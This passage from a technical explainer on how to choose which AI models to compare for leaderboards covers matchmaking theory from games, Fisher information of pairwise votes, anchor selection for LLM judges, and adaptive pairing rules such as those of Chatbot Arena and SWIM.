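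$$q = \sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}{2(2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)}\right)$$

The exponential lowers the score when the means differ, and the square root lowers it when either skill is uncertain, even if the means are equal. With the default settings, 2β² is 34.7 and a newcomer's σ² is 69.4, so two newcomers score √(34.7/173.6) ≈ 0.45. Two players who have equal means and each have a σ of 1 score √(34.7/36.7) ≈ 0.97.

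Good matchmaking and the search for informative matches only partly share a goal. Herbrich and colleagues remark that the goal is the same, because match quality depends on how unpredictable the result is. But in both of these examples the predicted chance of winning is 50%, so the results are equally hard to predict. The newcomers' match gets a lower quality score because their true skills are probably far apart, which would make the game one-sided. A one-sided game is less enjoyable for the players but useful for measuring skill, because the result shows which of the two is likely to be much stronger.

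TrueSkill's own update rule gives the size of the difference. If the means are equal and draws are impossible, a game reduces each player's variance σ² by this fraction:

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$$

| Pairing, both means 25 | Match quality | σ before and after one game |
|---|---|---|
| Two newcomers | 0.45 | 8.33 to 7.19 for both |
| Newcomer and established player | 0.57 | 8.33 to 6.34 for the newcomer; 1 to 0.997 for the other |
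| Two established players | 0.97 | 1 to 0.991 for both |

A rule that always picked the highest-quality match would pair the two established players and reduce the uncertainty about their skill by less than 1%.

When a newcomer has already asked for a game and the system only has to choose an opponent, a fair match is also an informative one. According to Microsoft Research, TrueSkill ranks an established average player above another newcomer as an opponent, because the other newcomer could be anything from a beginner to an expert. Match quality for the newcomer is 57.6% against the established average player (level 25) and 5.7% against an established bad player, and the game against the average player also reveals much more about the newcomer's skill. Liu and colleagues reached a similar result from the Glicko formulas, in which a player's RD falls fastest against opponents with similar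 ratings and low RDs.

But fairness alone is no reason to prioritize newcomers when choosing matches. Evaluators do have a reason to prioritize new models, because a vote on a model with an uncertain rating usually changes the ranking more than a vote on two well-measured ones. Glickman and Jensen (2005) designed their chess pairings with the same aim in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*.

### What game companies optimise

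Some games put other factors ahead of skill. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) lists connection quality as the first priority for the shooter Call of Duty and waiting time as the second. Skill is one of several lesser factors, alongside the player's device and recently played maps. When good matches are scarce, the software relaxes its skill limits faster than its connection limits. The connection limit also loosens as a player waits, up to a fixed cutoff. GameSpot's *Call Of Duty's Matchmaking Secrets Revealed* reports that 95% of players get a match within 20 milliseconds of their best data centre.

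The best players wait longest for a match. When one of the world's top hundred players of an Xbox game asked why, Microsoft Research answered that perhaps only 1,000 people, spread over 24 time zones, would be a perfect match. The alternative to waiting was a quick match against a much weaker player.

Activision judges its matchmaking largely by whether people keep playing. In early 2024 it loosened the skill limits for half of its North American players and compared them with the other half. After a month, fewer players with the looser limits had returned in every skill group except the top tenth, and 80% of players were more likely to quit during a match. The top tenth returned more often and quit less, presumably because they faced weaker opponents.

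Activision predicts a spiral in which the weakest players leave, the next weakest become the new bottom group, and then those players leave too. The test was too short to show this, and Activision is defending its own system, but the measured differences come from a direct comparison of real players.

The company also has to guard against "reverse boosting", in which players lower their own rating to get easier games. A rating based only on the ratio of kills to deaths would make this easy, because players could lower it by killing their own character.

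### Pairing people to keep them playing

*EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), short for engagement-optimized matchmaking, makes player retention the goal of matchmaking. Most of the team worked at the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA). The paper starts from the fact that players' recent results help predict whether they will stop playing, which the industry calls churn. In one EA game, 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped for at least a week, compared with about 2.7% of those who had lost two and then won, and 3.7% of those who had won three in a row.

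Their method treats each possible pairing as having a cost, which is the sum of the two players' chances of stopping afterwards. To keep this manageable, they assume that an opponent affects a player's decision to stop only through the result of the game. The cost of pairing players *i* and *j* is then

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid i, j)\,\bigl[c(s_i, o) + c(s_j, \bar{o})\bigr]$$

where *o* is a win, draw or loss for player *i*, *ō* is the same result from player *j*'s side, and *c*(*s*, *o*) is the chance that a player with history *s* stops after that result. The probabilities *P* come from the players' Glicko ratings. The software then pairs everyone in the waiting pool so that the total cost is as low as possible. This is a standard problem called minimum-weight perfect matching, and known algorithms solve it in time proportional, at worst, to the cube of the number of players.

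The churn figures from the EA game show why matching players to reduce churn leads to uneven matches. Suppose A has lost two games in a row and B has won two, and ignore draws. If A wins, the chance that each player will stop playing is 2.7% for A and 4.9% for B, a total of 7.6%. If B wins, it is 5.1% for A and 3.7% for B, a total of 8.8%. The average total is therefore 8.2% for an even match and 7.8% for one that A has an 80% chance of winning, so software that minimizes churn should match A with an opponent whom A will probably beat.

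Chen and colleagues also work out when pairing equals is the best policy, assuming that only the next result, not a player's history, affects whether the player quits. If one win and one loss drive away more players than two draws, the software should pair equals to get more draws. If draws drive away more, pairing equals is the worst possible rule. This reasoning depends on equals drawing more often, but in the EA game about 20% of matches were draws whatever the skill gap. Any gain in that game had to come from the players' histories.

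The team tested the method by simulation, using data from 36.9 million one-against-one matches among 1.68 million players. In each round, the program filled a waiting pool, paired the players, and counted how many would play again within eight hours. These are the averages over 10,000 rounds:

| Players in pool | Engagement-optimized | Equal skill | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.90 | 52.52 | 51.81 |
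| 200 | 104.24 | 103.96 | 103.97 |
| 300 | 157.50 | 156.05 | 156.09 |
| 400 | 209.37 | 207.43 | 207.09 |
| 500 | 261.19 | 259.24 | 259.65 |

In pools of 200 or more, the optimised pairings kept between 0.3% and 0.9% more players than equal-skill pairings. Chen and colleagues put the average gain at 0.7% per round and calculate that it would compound to 15% over 20 rounds. That average leaves out the pool of 100, where equal-skill pairing did better by more than 1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance and the smaller choice of opponents may explain this, but chance alone should not produce a gap that large over 10,000 rounds.

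A bigger problem is that the same churn model chose the pairs and decided which simulated players quit. The simulation therefore estimates what the method could gain if the model is right, but gives no evidence that real players would behave that way. In the simulation, random pairing did about as well as equal-skill pairing, whereas Activision's real players mostly left sooner when matchmaking gave skill less weight. The two games may differ, since Call of Duty is mainly played in teams and one-sided matches may be more annoying there.

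Chen and colleagues note that the same method could maximise playing time or spending. An evaluator could also use it to maximise expected information instead of minimising churn. However, volunteer voters who keep getting two poor answers may not come back, so a public site has some reason to show its best models more often than an accurate ranking requires.

| Matchmaking goal | Does an AI evaluator share it? |
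|---|---|
| Give both sides a fair chance of winning | No, except where an even pairing is also informative |
| Learn a newcomer's strength quickly | Yes, and for its own sake, not just to arrange better games later |
| Track changes in skill | Only for models that a company may alter |
| Keep waiting times short | On a live site, because voters wait for both answers; hardly at all in offline tests |
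| Find a good connection | No, although slow or failed responses can distort votes |
| Balance teams | No, when each side is a single model |
| Keep participants coming back | For volunteer voters, but not for models |
| Increase playing time or spending | No |
| Prevent manipulation of ratings | Yes, because developers benefit from a high rank |

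## How close in strength opponents should be

In Glicko and TrueSkill, games against opponents of similar strength provide the most information about a newcomer. An evaluator of AI models needs a more exact rule, because a limited budget often forces a choice between a vote on two models 50 Elo points apart and a vote on two models 400 points apart. The vote on the closer pair is more informative, but that does not justify comparing only models with similar ratings.

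### How much one vote reveals

Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows the uncertainty about an unknown quantity. Here the unknown is the rating gap *d* between two models, and the stronger one wins with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Let *y* be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the result is

$$y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

When *d* changes slightly, *p* changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), so the slope of this expression works out as *y* − *p*. Differentiating again gives −*p*(1 − *p*). Fisher information is the expected second derivative with the sign reversed:

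$$I(d) = p(1-p)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a game gives about the rating gap between two models is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's probability of winning. This product peaks at 0.25 for an even match and falls towards zero as the match becomes lopsided. The favourite nearly always wins with a gap of either 600 or 800 points, so another win barely helps to tell the two gaps apart.

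Information from separate votes adds up. After *n* votes on a pair, the standard error of the gap in Elo points is about

$$\frac{173.7}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

| Gap in Elo points | Favourite wins | Information relative to an even match | Votes worth 100 on an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 92% | 109 |
| 200 | 76% | 73% | 137 |
| 300 | 85% | 51% | 195 |
| 400 | 91% | 33% | 303 |
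| 600 | 97% | 12% | 841 |
| 800 | 99% | 4% | 2,550 |

Pairing a model with an opponent 100 rating points away yields only 8% less information than pairing it with an exact equal, so there is little reason to search for one. The loss grows quickly beyond 300 points.

When there are few votes, lopsided pairs also cause a problem that the formula doesn't account for. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that estimates become especially unreliable once one item beats the other more than 91% of the time, a gap of about 400 Elo points. One reason is that the judges may all agree. If 20 people compare two models 400 points apart, there is a 15% chance that all 20 pick the stronger one, compared with 0.4% for models 200 points apart. In their simulations, including these unanimous results made the estimated gaps too large on average, and discarding them made the gaps too small.

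### Measuring a gap through other models

Suppose model A is 400 points ahead of model C, with model B halfway between them, and an evaluator has 300 votes to estimate the gap between A and C. If all 300 votes compare A with C directly, the estimate has a standard error of 35 points. If 150 votes compare A with B and 150 compare B with C, each of the two gaps has a standard error of 33 points. Since the errors are independent, the sum of the gaps has a standard error of 33 × √2, or 47 points.

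Comparing the two models directly is therefore better than comparing each with a model between them in strength. Splitting the vote budget across two comparisons doubles the variance of each measured gap, and adding the two gaps doubles it again. Votes between closer opponents would have to be four times as informative to make up for this, and here they are only 2.2 times as informative.

In general, if the evaluator covers a distance in *k* equal steps with *n* votes in total, the variance is proportional to

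$$\frac{k^2}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

where *p* is now the favourite's chance of winning across a single step. These are the standard errors with 300 votes:

| Route | 400-point gap | 800-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 35 | 101 |
| One intermediate model | 47 | 70 |
| Three intermediate models | 84 | 94 |

When two models are 800 points apart, comparing them through three intermediate models is slightly more informative than comparing them directly, and using a single intermediate is better still. One intermediate becomes better than direct comparison at a gap of about 580 points. Over a long distance, the most efficient step is about 417 points, at which the favourite wins 92% of the time. Chains of near neighbours are therefore a poor way to measure how far apart two distant models are.

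The figure of 101 is also optimistic. With 300 votes at an 800-point gap, the weaker model should win about three times and has a 5% chance of never winning, in which case the gap has no finite estimate. However, the chain, unlike the direct comparison, relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that gaps add up.

### Measuring every gap at once

A leaderboard needs a rating for B as well, so votes that involve B are useful in their own right. To weigh these different uses, the evaluator has to consider the whole comparison graph. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, do this for a live leaderboard of the same name. They give each pair of models a weight equal to the number of votes times the information per vote:

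$$w_{ij} = n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

The weights go into a matrix *L* with one row and one column for each model. The diagonal entry for a model is the sum of its weights with all the others, and the entry for a pair is minus the pair's weight. Mathematicians call this the weighted Laplacian of the graph. With 100 votes on each pair of A, B and C, it is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 26.52 & -18.25 & -8.26 \\ -18.25 & 36.51 & -18.25 \\ -8.26 & -18.25 & 26.52 \end{pmatrix}$$

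Up to a change of units, *L* is the Fisher information about all the ratings together. The variance for a single gap is one divided by the information, and for several ratings the evaluator inverts the matrix. Adding the same amount to all the ratings changes no prediction, so every row of *L* sums to zero, apart from rounding, and *L* has no ordinary inverse. Wang and colleagues therefore use the pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute that amounts to fixing the average rating at zero. Its diagonal entries are the approximate variances of the individual ratings, and their sum is the trace.

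An electrical network follows the same mathematics. If each pair is a wire that conducts in proportion to its weight, the variance of the estimated gap between two models equals the resistance between them. Resistance adds up along a chain of wires, so long chains give less precise estimates, while parallel wires reduce resistance. The trace equals the sum of the resistances between all pairs, divided by the number of models. Minimising the trace therefore minimises the average squared error over every pair, including pairs that are far apart.

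Here are four ways to spend 300 votes on A, B and C, again with 200 points between neighbours:

| Votes on A–B, B–C, A–C | Standard error, A–B or B–C | Standard error, A–C | Total variance (trace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 150, 0 | 33.2 | 47.0 | 1,470 |
| 115, 115, 70 | 34.4 | 43.1 | 1,406 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 1,419 |
| 0, 0, 300 | no estimate | 34.9 | infinite |

The total is lowest when about 70 votes go to the distant pair. Each of those votes is less informative, but together they create a second path between the ends. The top three rows differ only slightly, so an evaluator who gets the split somewhat wrong loses little.

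Another common criterion, the determinant, selects the schedule that minimises the volume of the region in which all the ratings jointly probably lie. Statisticians call this schedule D-optimal. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) studies such schedules for the Bradley–Terry model and represents a pair that should receive no votes as a missing link in the graph. For A, B and C, the D-optimal schedule is the first row of the table, with no votes on the distant pair. The two criteria favour different schedules even in this small example, and neither directly measures the chance of putting two models in the wrong order. The errors between neighbours matter most for that chance, which also favours the first row.

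Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk compared similar schedules by simulating five items, each of which beat the next 75% of the time, a gap of roughly 190 Elo points. With the same total number of votes, comparing only the four neighbouring pairs was about as accurate as comparing all ten pairs and gave more stable estimates. They caution that the result holds only for those conditions.

To compare only neighbours, though, the evaluator has to know roughly which models are close in strength. This is often obvious in image compression, where a lower bit rate gives a worse picture. The order of twenty language models is less obvious, and the weights in *L* depend on the ratings the evaluator is trying to find.

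### Pairing by expected information gain

Glickman and Jensen deal with this circularity by starting from a probability distribution over the players' strengths, called the prior. It can contain earlier ratings, and it can be wide where little is known. Each possible result of a game would turn the prior into a different updated distribution, the posterior. They measure the size of that change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(posterior/prior) under the posterior. The expected gain from pairing *i* with *j* is then

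$$G_{ij} = \sum_{y} P(y)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{posterior after } y \,\|\, \text{prior}\big)$$

where *y* runs over the possible results. If the prior is roughly normal and a single vote changes it only a little, this is close to

$$G_{ij} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,v_{ij}\big)$$

where *v* is the current variance of the gap between the two players. The gain is large only if the result is hard to predict and the gap is still uncertain. Take two models with equal ratings whose gap has a standard error of 20 points, and two others that seem to be 200 points apart, give or take 150. A vote on the second pair has an expected gain more than thirty times as large, although its result is easier to predict. A rule that looks only at closeness would choose the wrong pair.

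Every player in a tournament needs an opponent in each round, so Glickman and Jensen choose the set of pairings with the largest total information gain. The engagement-optimized system at Electronic Arts solves the same kind of matching problem, but for player retention. An evaluator who needs only a single vote can take the best pair without matching. Matching is useful when the evaluator sends out votes in batches. If one new model has a very uncertain rating, the twenty best pairs may all include it, and matching spreads the batch over more models.

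Führlich and colleagues report that Glickman and Jensen's method beat both random pairing and the Swiss system in simulated events with at least 16 rounds. The method needs little computation for twenty models, which form only 190 pairs. With thousands of items, it needs so much that software has to use approximations or consider only some of the pairs.

School examiners have tried adaptive pairing too. In comparative judgement, they decide which of two pieces of pupils' work is better, and Alastair Pollitt proposed pairing pieces of similar quality. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports his claim that this gives equally reliable ratings from fewer judgements than random pairing. But early estimates can be badly wrong, so two pieces that look equal after three judgements each may differ greatly in quality. *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*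 (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2020) therefore introduces a way of choosing pairs that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates, as Glickman and Jensen's method does.

### Setting a maximum gap

A simpler rule is to set a maximum rating gap and choose among the pairs within it. Inclusion Arena does roughly this, using votes collected inside two apps, one for chatting with fictional characters and one for everyday tasks. A few placement matches give each new model a rough starting rating. After that, the system mostly pairs models with similar ratings, which Wang and colleagues call proximity sampling.

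They used simulations to help choose the limit. They gave 100 imaginary models true ratings between 400 and 1400, generated 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 votes under different limits, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of votes. They let some votes fall outside the limit, as happens on a real platform. The fitted ratings and the order of the models were closest to the true ones with a limit of about 150 points.

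At that limit, the favourite wins at most 70% of the time, and every vote provides at least 83% as much information as a vote in an even match. If the models are spread evenly, a model in the middle has about 30 possible opponents. Thousands of paths then connect the top of the table to the bottom, so errors do not build up as they do along a single chain. This is one reason the best limit is much smaller than the ideal 417-point step in a chain. The other is that the evaluator wants ratings for all the models, not just the two at the ends.

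Wang and colleagues also calculated the trace for 100 models spread over 1,000 points, with 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million votes. As the limit widened, the total variance first fell and then rose. They explain that widening the limit slightly has two effects. It allows new pairs, which add paths and reduce the variance. But the number of votes is fixed, so the new pairs take votes away from closer ones, which increases the variance. Both effects shrink as the limit grows. The reduction is larger at first, and the best limit is where the two effects are equal in size.

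Proximity sampling reduced the total variance by 37% with 10,000 votes and by 32% with 1 million, compared with random pairing of all 100 models. Random pairing would need about 59% and 46% more votes, respectively, to match this. Standard errors fell less, by about 21% and 17%, because they depend on the square root of the variance.

Wang and colleagues take the difference between 37% and 32% as a sign that their method is most useful when data are scarce. The formula only weakly supports this. It makes variance inversely proportional to the number of votes, so if each pair's share of the votes stayed the same, the percentage saving would be the same for any budget. The difference probably arises because 10,000 random votes spread very unevenly over 4,950 pairs, and more even random pairing might remove some of it. In the version with realistic sampling, the curve was fairly flat near its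 lowest point, so the exact limit is not critical.

The advantage was smaller with real votes. Wang and colleagues replayed 1,093,875 votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, using the first 20% to set initial ratings and then adding later votes according to different rules. Proximity sampling did worse than the site's own mix of pairs until the limit on the rating gap reached about 250 points, because the real data contained too few votes between close models to link all the models well. With wider limits, it reached a typical rating error of 3.07 points using 66% of the votes, about one-eighth fewer than the 75% that the site's own mix needed to reach 3.00.

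Even this comparison is not entirely independent, because the "true" ratings came from the same million votes, and any method gets closer to them as it includes more of the data. Requiring each model to appear in a minimum number of the selected comparisons made the ratings worse. Many models had too few close neighbours in the data, so the rule added lopsided pairs to reach the minimum.

### Using one opponent for every model

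Many automated benchmarks compare every model with the same anchor instead of choosing opponents for each one, and an LLM judge decides each comparison. Twenty models, including the anchor, then need only 19 pairings, and each additional model adds one. But the comparison graph is a star, so any two models besides the anchor can be compared only indirectly, through their results against it.

Comparing every model only with a single anchor model makes the estimated gaps between the other models less precise, as the Laplacian of the comparison graph shows. Suppose an evaluator has a fixed number of independent votes to compare twenty equally strong models. The estimated gap between any two models other than the anchor has twice the variance it would have if the evaluator spread the votes evenly over all 190 pairs. If the anchor is 400 Elo points stronger than the rest, each vote carries only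 about a third as much information, and the variance is about six times what an even spread would give. Developers often make the mistake of choosing an anchor much stronger than the other models, because the best available model seems a natural standard of comparison.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how the choice of anchor affects model rankings. Five LLM judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult technical questions and creative writing tasks, for a total of 866,250 judgments. The researchers used all the pairs to build a reference ranking for each judge. They then took each model in turn as the anchor, ranked the models using only comparisons against that anchor, and checked how closely the ranking matched the reference.

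Agreement here is measured by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-table model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with 0.818. The 22 models form 231 pairs, of which about 5 were in the wrong order with Gemma as the anchor and 21 with o3. Agreement was highest with anchors from the middle of the ranking and lowest with those at either end.

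The evidence against strong anchors is more consistent than the evidence against weak ones, since o3 was the worst anchor under all five judges. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model, was a poor anchor under three judges but exceeded 0.90 under the other two. The judges ranked the models somewhat differently, so it may not have been near the bottom for all of them.

The number of model pairs an anchor can distinguish explains the inverted U. Suppose that on a given prompt the anchor loses to *k* of the other 21 models and beats the rest. The results separate the *k* winners from the 21 − *k* losers but do not separate models within either group, so they distinguish *k*(21 − *k*) of the 210 pairs. That is 110 pairs (52%) when *k* is 10, 20 pairs when *k* is 1, and none when *k* is 0. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so about two-thirds of the judgments against it gave no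 information about the order of the other models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if judges give the two different verdicts against the anchor. Their judges could call a win slight or clear, so the share of informative prompts can exceed the 52% from the simple count. The share averaged 45% across all pairs of models with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. Even with o3 Mini, an average of 39% of the prompts did not help order a pair.

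They also calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are equal. The calculation uses a one-sided sign test, which counts the prompts on which each model did better against the anchor and ignores ties.

| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts, best anchor (61% informative) | Total prompts, o3 as anchor (45% informative) |
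|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60% share with any of the anchors, but not a 55% share, even with the best one. With an average anchor, a test that also uses the size of each win reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a 55% share from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has. Since leading models are often close in strength, much of the order at the top of such a benchmark may be due to chance.

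More prompts do not fully make up for a bad anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. At about 600 prompts, the average anchor agreed with the human ranking as well as the all-pairs ranking did, but using o3 as the anchor still gave much worse agreement. Noise may explain part of the remaining gap. Cycles in the judges' preferences may explain another part, since they make a ranking depend on the choice of anchor.

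The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The five judges' all-pairs rankings had taus of 0.33 to 0.51 with the human ranking, a range of 0.18. For a single judge, switching from the worst anchor to the best changed the tau by 0.18 to 0.31. Even the all-pairs taus are fairly low, so a good anchor mostly helps to reproduce the judge's ranking, which may differ from that of human voters.

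An evaluator can find a reasonable anchor by testing candidates on a few prompts. With ten prompts and at least three models to compare, the estimated share of informative prompts correlated above 0.86 with the share on the full benchmark, and the small sample reliably showed that the strongest and weakest models were poor choices. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend running this check first and publishing the anchor's share of informative prompts with the results.

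They would avoid an outside anchor when ranking only two or three models. Comparing all three pairs among three models takes the same number of judgments as comparing each of them with a fourth. But a model of any strength is the right anchor when the evaluator specifically wants a comparison with it, for instance when a developer wants to know whether a new training method beats the old one.

The best anchor for a leaderboard has to change as stronger models arrive, because a model that once ranked in the middle falls toward the bottom. Even a model in the middle of 22 may be far too weak to separate the top five. Replacing the anchor means comparing all the current models with the new one, which offsets some of the comparisons saved by using a single anchor.

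## Choosing which AI models to compare next

An evaluator who doesn't compare every model against a single anchor has to choose both models for each vote, usually while new models keep arriving. Most working systems start with random pairs, estimate roughly where each new model ranks, assign further votes according to the goal of the evaluation, and keep some pairs random throughout. Getting enough votes for a new model matters much more than choosing its opponents cleverly, at least when the goal is a ranking.

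### Starting with random pairs

Adaptive pairing uses ratings, which a new leaderboard doesn't have. When Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, its team chose pairs using a likely ranking of the models from earlier benchmarks. Chiang and colleagues wrote in the launch post that they later switched to uniform sampling, in which every pair has the same chance of being chosen, to cover the whole ranking better. If the benchmarks misplace a model, pairs that seem evenly matched are lopsided, and the pairs that would reveal the mistake get few votes. The team also had little need to save votes, because it had 4,700 for 36 pairs, or about 130 each.

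Inclusion Arena also began with random pairs. Wang and colleagues used them for about two weeks, until the ratings of the first ten or so models had settled, and then turned on their adaptive rules.

Drawing pairs independently at random leaves the vote counts uneven. With 190 pairs and 1,900 votes, the average is ten votes per pair, but about six pairs will get four or fewer by chance. An evaluator can avoid this by shuffling the list of pairs and working through it ten times. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) use a similar start for many of the ranking methods they test on game-playing programs. The first rounds cover every program on every task once, in shuffled order.

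### Placing a new model by binary search

Wang and colleagues use binary search to find a new model's approximate place in an existing ranking without comparing it with every ranked model. The search starts with the whole ranking, or with a narrower range if information about the model justifies one. The system pairs the new model with the model in the middle of the range for a fixed number of votes. If the new model wins more often than it loses, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. The search stops when the new model's win rate against an opponent is close to 50% or when fewer than three models remain in the range.

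The newcomer's starting rating comes from its last round of votes. If it won six of ten votes against a model rated 1300, the Bradley–Terry formula puts it 70 points higher, at 1370. Doubling the number of models in the table adds only one more round of votes.

Wang and colleagues used only ten votes per round when they replayed Chatbot Arena's data. With ten votes, a newcomer that is 100 points stronger than its opponent will lose most of them 11% of the time and tie 16% of the time. The search never goes back, so one unlucky round near the start can send a model into the wrong half of the table. Even when the search goes the right way, a gap measured with ten votes has a standard error of about 110 points. These errors are tolerable because the rating is provisional and the joint fit later uses all the votes.

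After placement, the system pairs the model with others within the rating limit, not necessarily the closest. When drawing the first model, it is more likely to pick one that has a pairing with few votes within the limit. It then draws an opponent from within the limit, again favouring pairings with few votes. If a model has too few neighbours within the limit, the system uses the nearest ones available.

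Wang and colleagues checked the stability of the resulting ratings by resampling their votes 100 times and doing the same with simulated votes on random pairs. Fifteen models had fewer votes under the adaptive rule than under random pairing, and 11 of those still had more stable ratings. Some recently added models had less stable ratings because they had received few votes so far.

### SWIM

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for LLM judges, called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). It is meant to replace the fixed anchor of AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, without requiring a full round robin. SWIM is closer to binary search than to a Swiss tournament, since every match involves the new model.

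SWIM adds models to the ranking one at a time. It first pairs the new model with a random ranked model, and the judge compares their answers to every prompt in the benchmark. SWIM then refits the Bradley–Terry ratings and pairs the new model with the closest-rated model it has not yet been compared with. It repeats this until the number of pairings reaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of ranked models, rounded up.

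AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Pairings to rank 20 models from scratch | Pairings to add one model to 32 | Prompts to judge for the added model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | 19 | 1 | 805 |
| SWIM | 65 | 5 | 4,025 |
| Round robin | 190 | 32 | 25,760 |

Xu and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers four times, twice in each order. They also kept the strength of the preference, so a 70% preference for one answer counted as 0.7 of a win. In a round robin, this produced rankings that agreed slightly better with human rankings than those produced by rounding every preference to a win or a loss.

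To test the rankings, they took 20 models, used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2024. Kendall's tau can be turned back into the number of model pairs, out of 190, that a method put in a different order from the human voters:

| Method | Tau | Pairs in a different order | Tau with length control | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
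| AlpacaEval's fixed anchor | 0.632 | 35 | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round robin | 0.684 | 30 | 0.863 | 13 |

Length control, a statistical correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, halved the number of disagreements, while replacing the anchor with a full round robin removed only four or five. An evaluator with limited time should therefore correct for length before redesigning the schedule.

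These figures are for the round robin. Xu and colleagues tested SWIM only without length control, on randomly chosen sets of models, with 2,000 trials for each set size. With about a third of the pairings, SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost exactly as well as the round robin did, and better than AlpacaEval at every set size.

Unlike Inclusion Arena's search, SWIM uses the margin of each result as well as the winner, and its 805 prompts per pairing are enough to measure the gap between two close models to within about 12 points. The same five pairings therefore both place the model and rate it. But a rating based on five opponents is vulnerable if the judge's verdicts on one of them are unusual. The 4,025 judgments could instead cover all 32 opponents, with about 126 prompts each. This would cost the same because an evaluator pays for LLM judging by the prompt, so the number of pairings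 is a misleading measure of cost.

### Chatbot Arena's adaptive rule

Machine-translation researchers looked for ways to rank systems with fewer human judgments well before chatbots became popular. In 2014 the organisers of WMT, an annual translation competition, began using TrueSkill to rank systems from people's relative judgments, and in 2017 they replaced those judgments with absolute scores.

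Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule tries to estimate the win rate of every pair. Chiang and colleagues set the chance of drawing a pair *a* in proportion to how much one more vote should narrow its confidence interval:

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}}$$

*n* is the number of votes on the pair so far, and Σ̂ is the estimated variance behind its win rate. The first square root is the standard error with the current votes, and the second is the standard error after one more vote. If two pairs have the same variance, but one has 25 votes and the other has 100, the rule picks the pair with 25 votes about eight times as often.

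The number of votes a pair already has matters much more than how close the two models are, so the rule does little to concentrate votes on close models. Suppose the variance is that of a win-or-lose vote, *p*(1 − *p*). When both pairs have the same number of votes, the rule draws an even pair 1.7 times as often as a pair 400 points apart. But the extra votes then lower the even pair's chances of being drawn, and in the long run it gets only about 25% more votes than the other pair.

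Chiang and colleagues tested it by simulation. They fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to 213,576 real votes, generated new votes from those ratings, and counted how many each method needed:

| Target | Random pairs | Adaptive rule | Extra votes needed with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pair win rates, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 54% |
| Ratings, to a precision of 0.3 (about 52 Elo points) | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

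The gain nearly vanishes for ratings because votes on each pair of models also provide information about other pairs in the comparison graph. Without further assumptions, only votes between A and B can be used to estimate their head-to-head win rate. But the estimate of their rating gap also uses each model's results against the other models. With twenty equally strong models and the same number of votes on every pair, votes between A and B supply only a tenth of the information about their rating gap.

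If random sampling gives that pair half its fair share of votes, the standard error of its win rate grows by 41%, while that of its rating gap grows by less than 3%. A rule that corrects such shortages is therefore valuable for the table of win rates but makes almost no difference to the leaderboard. The rule is also designed to narrow the intervals of win rates, whereas a leaderboard needs narrow intervals for ratings. Finally, the ratings fit weights each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection, which partly undoes any concentration of votes.

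In this simulation, the Bradley–Terry model held exactly. If real win rates depart from it, direct votes on a pair become more valuable, and so does a pairing rule that spreads votes well across pairs.

### UniCBE

When a benchmark has a fixed list of prompts, the evaluator must also choose which prompt to use for the next comparison. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *UNICBE*, found that this choice affects the results more than the choice of opponent. They scaled the models' scores to average 1 and measured how much a score from partial data differed from the score on the full data. A score from one prompt was off by more than 0.25 on average, and a score from one opponent by about 0.05.

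Their method, UniCBE, gives every combination of two models *i* and *j* and a prompt *k* a weight that is the product of three parts:

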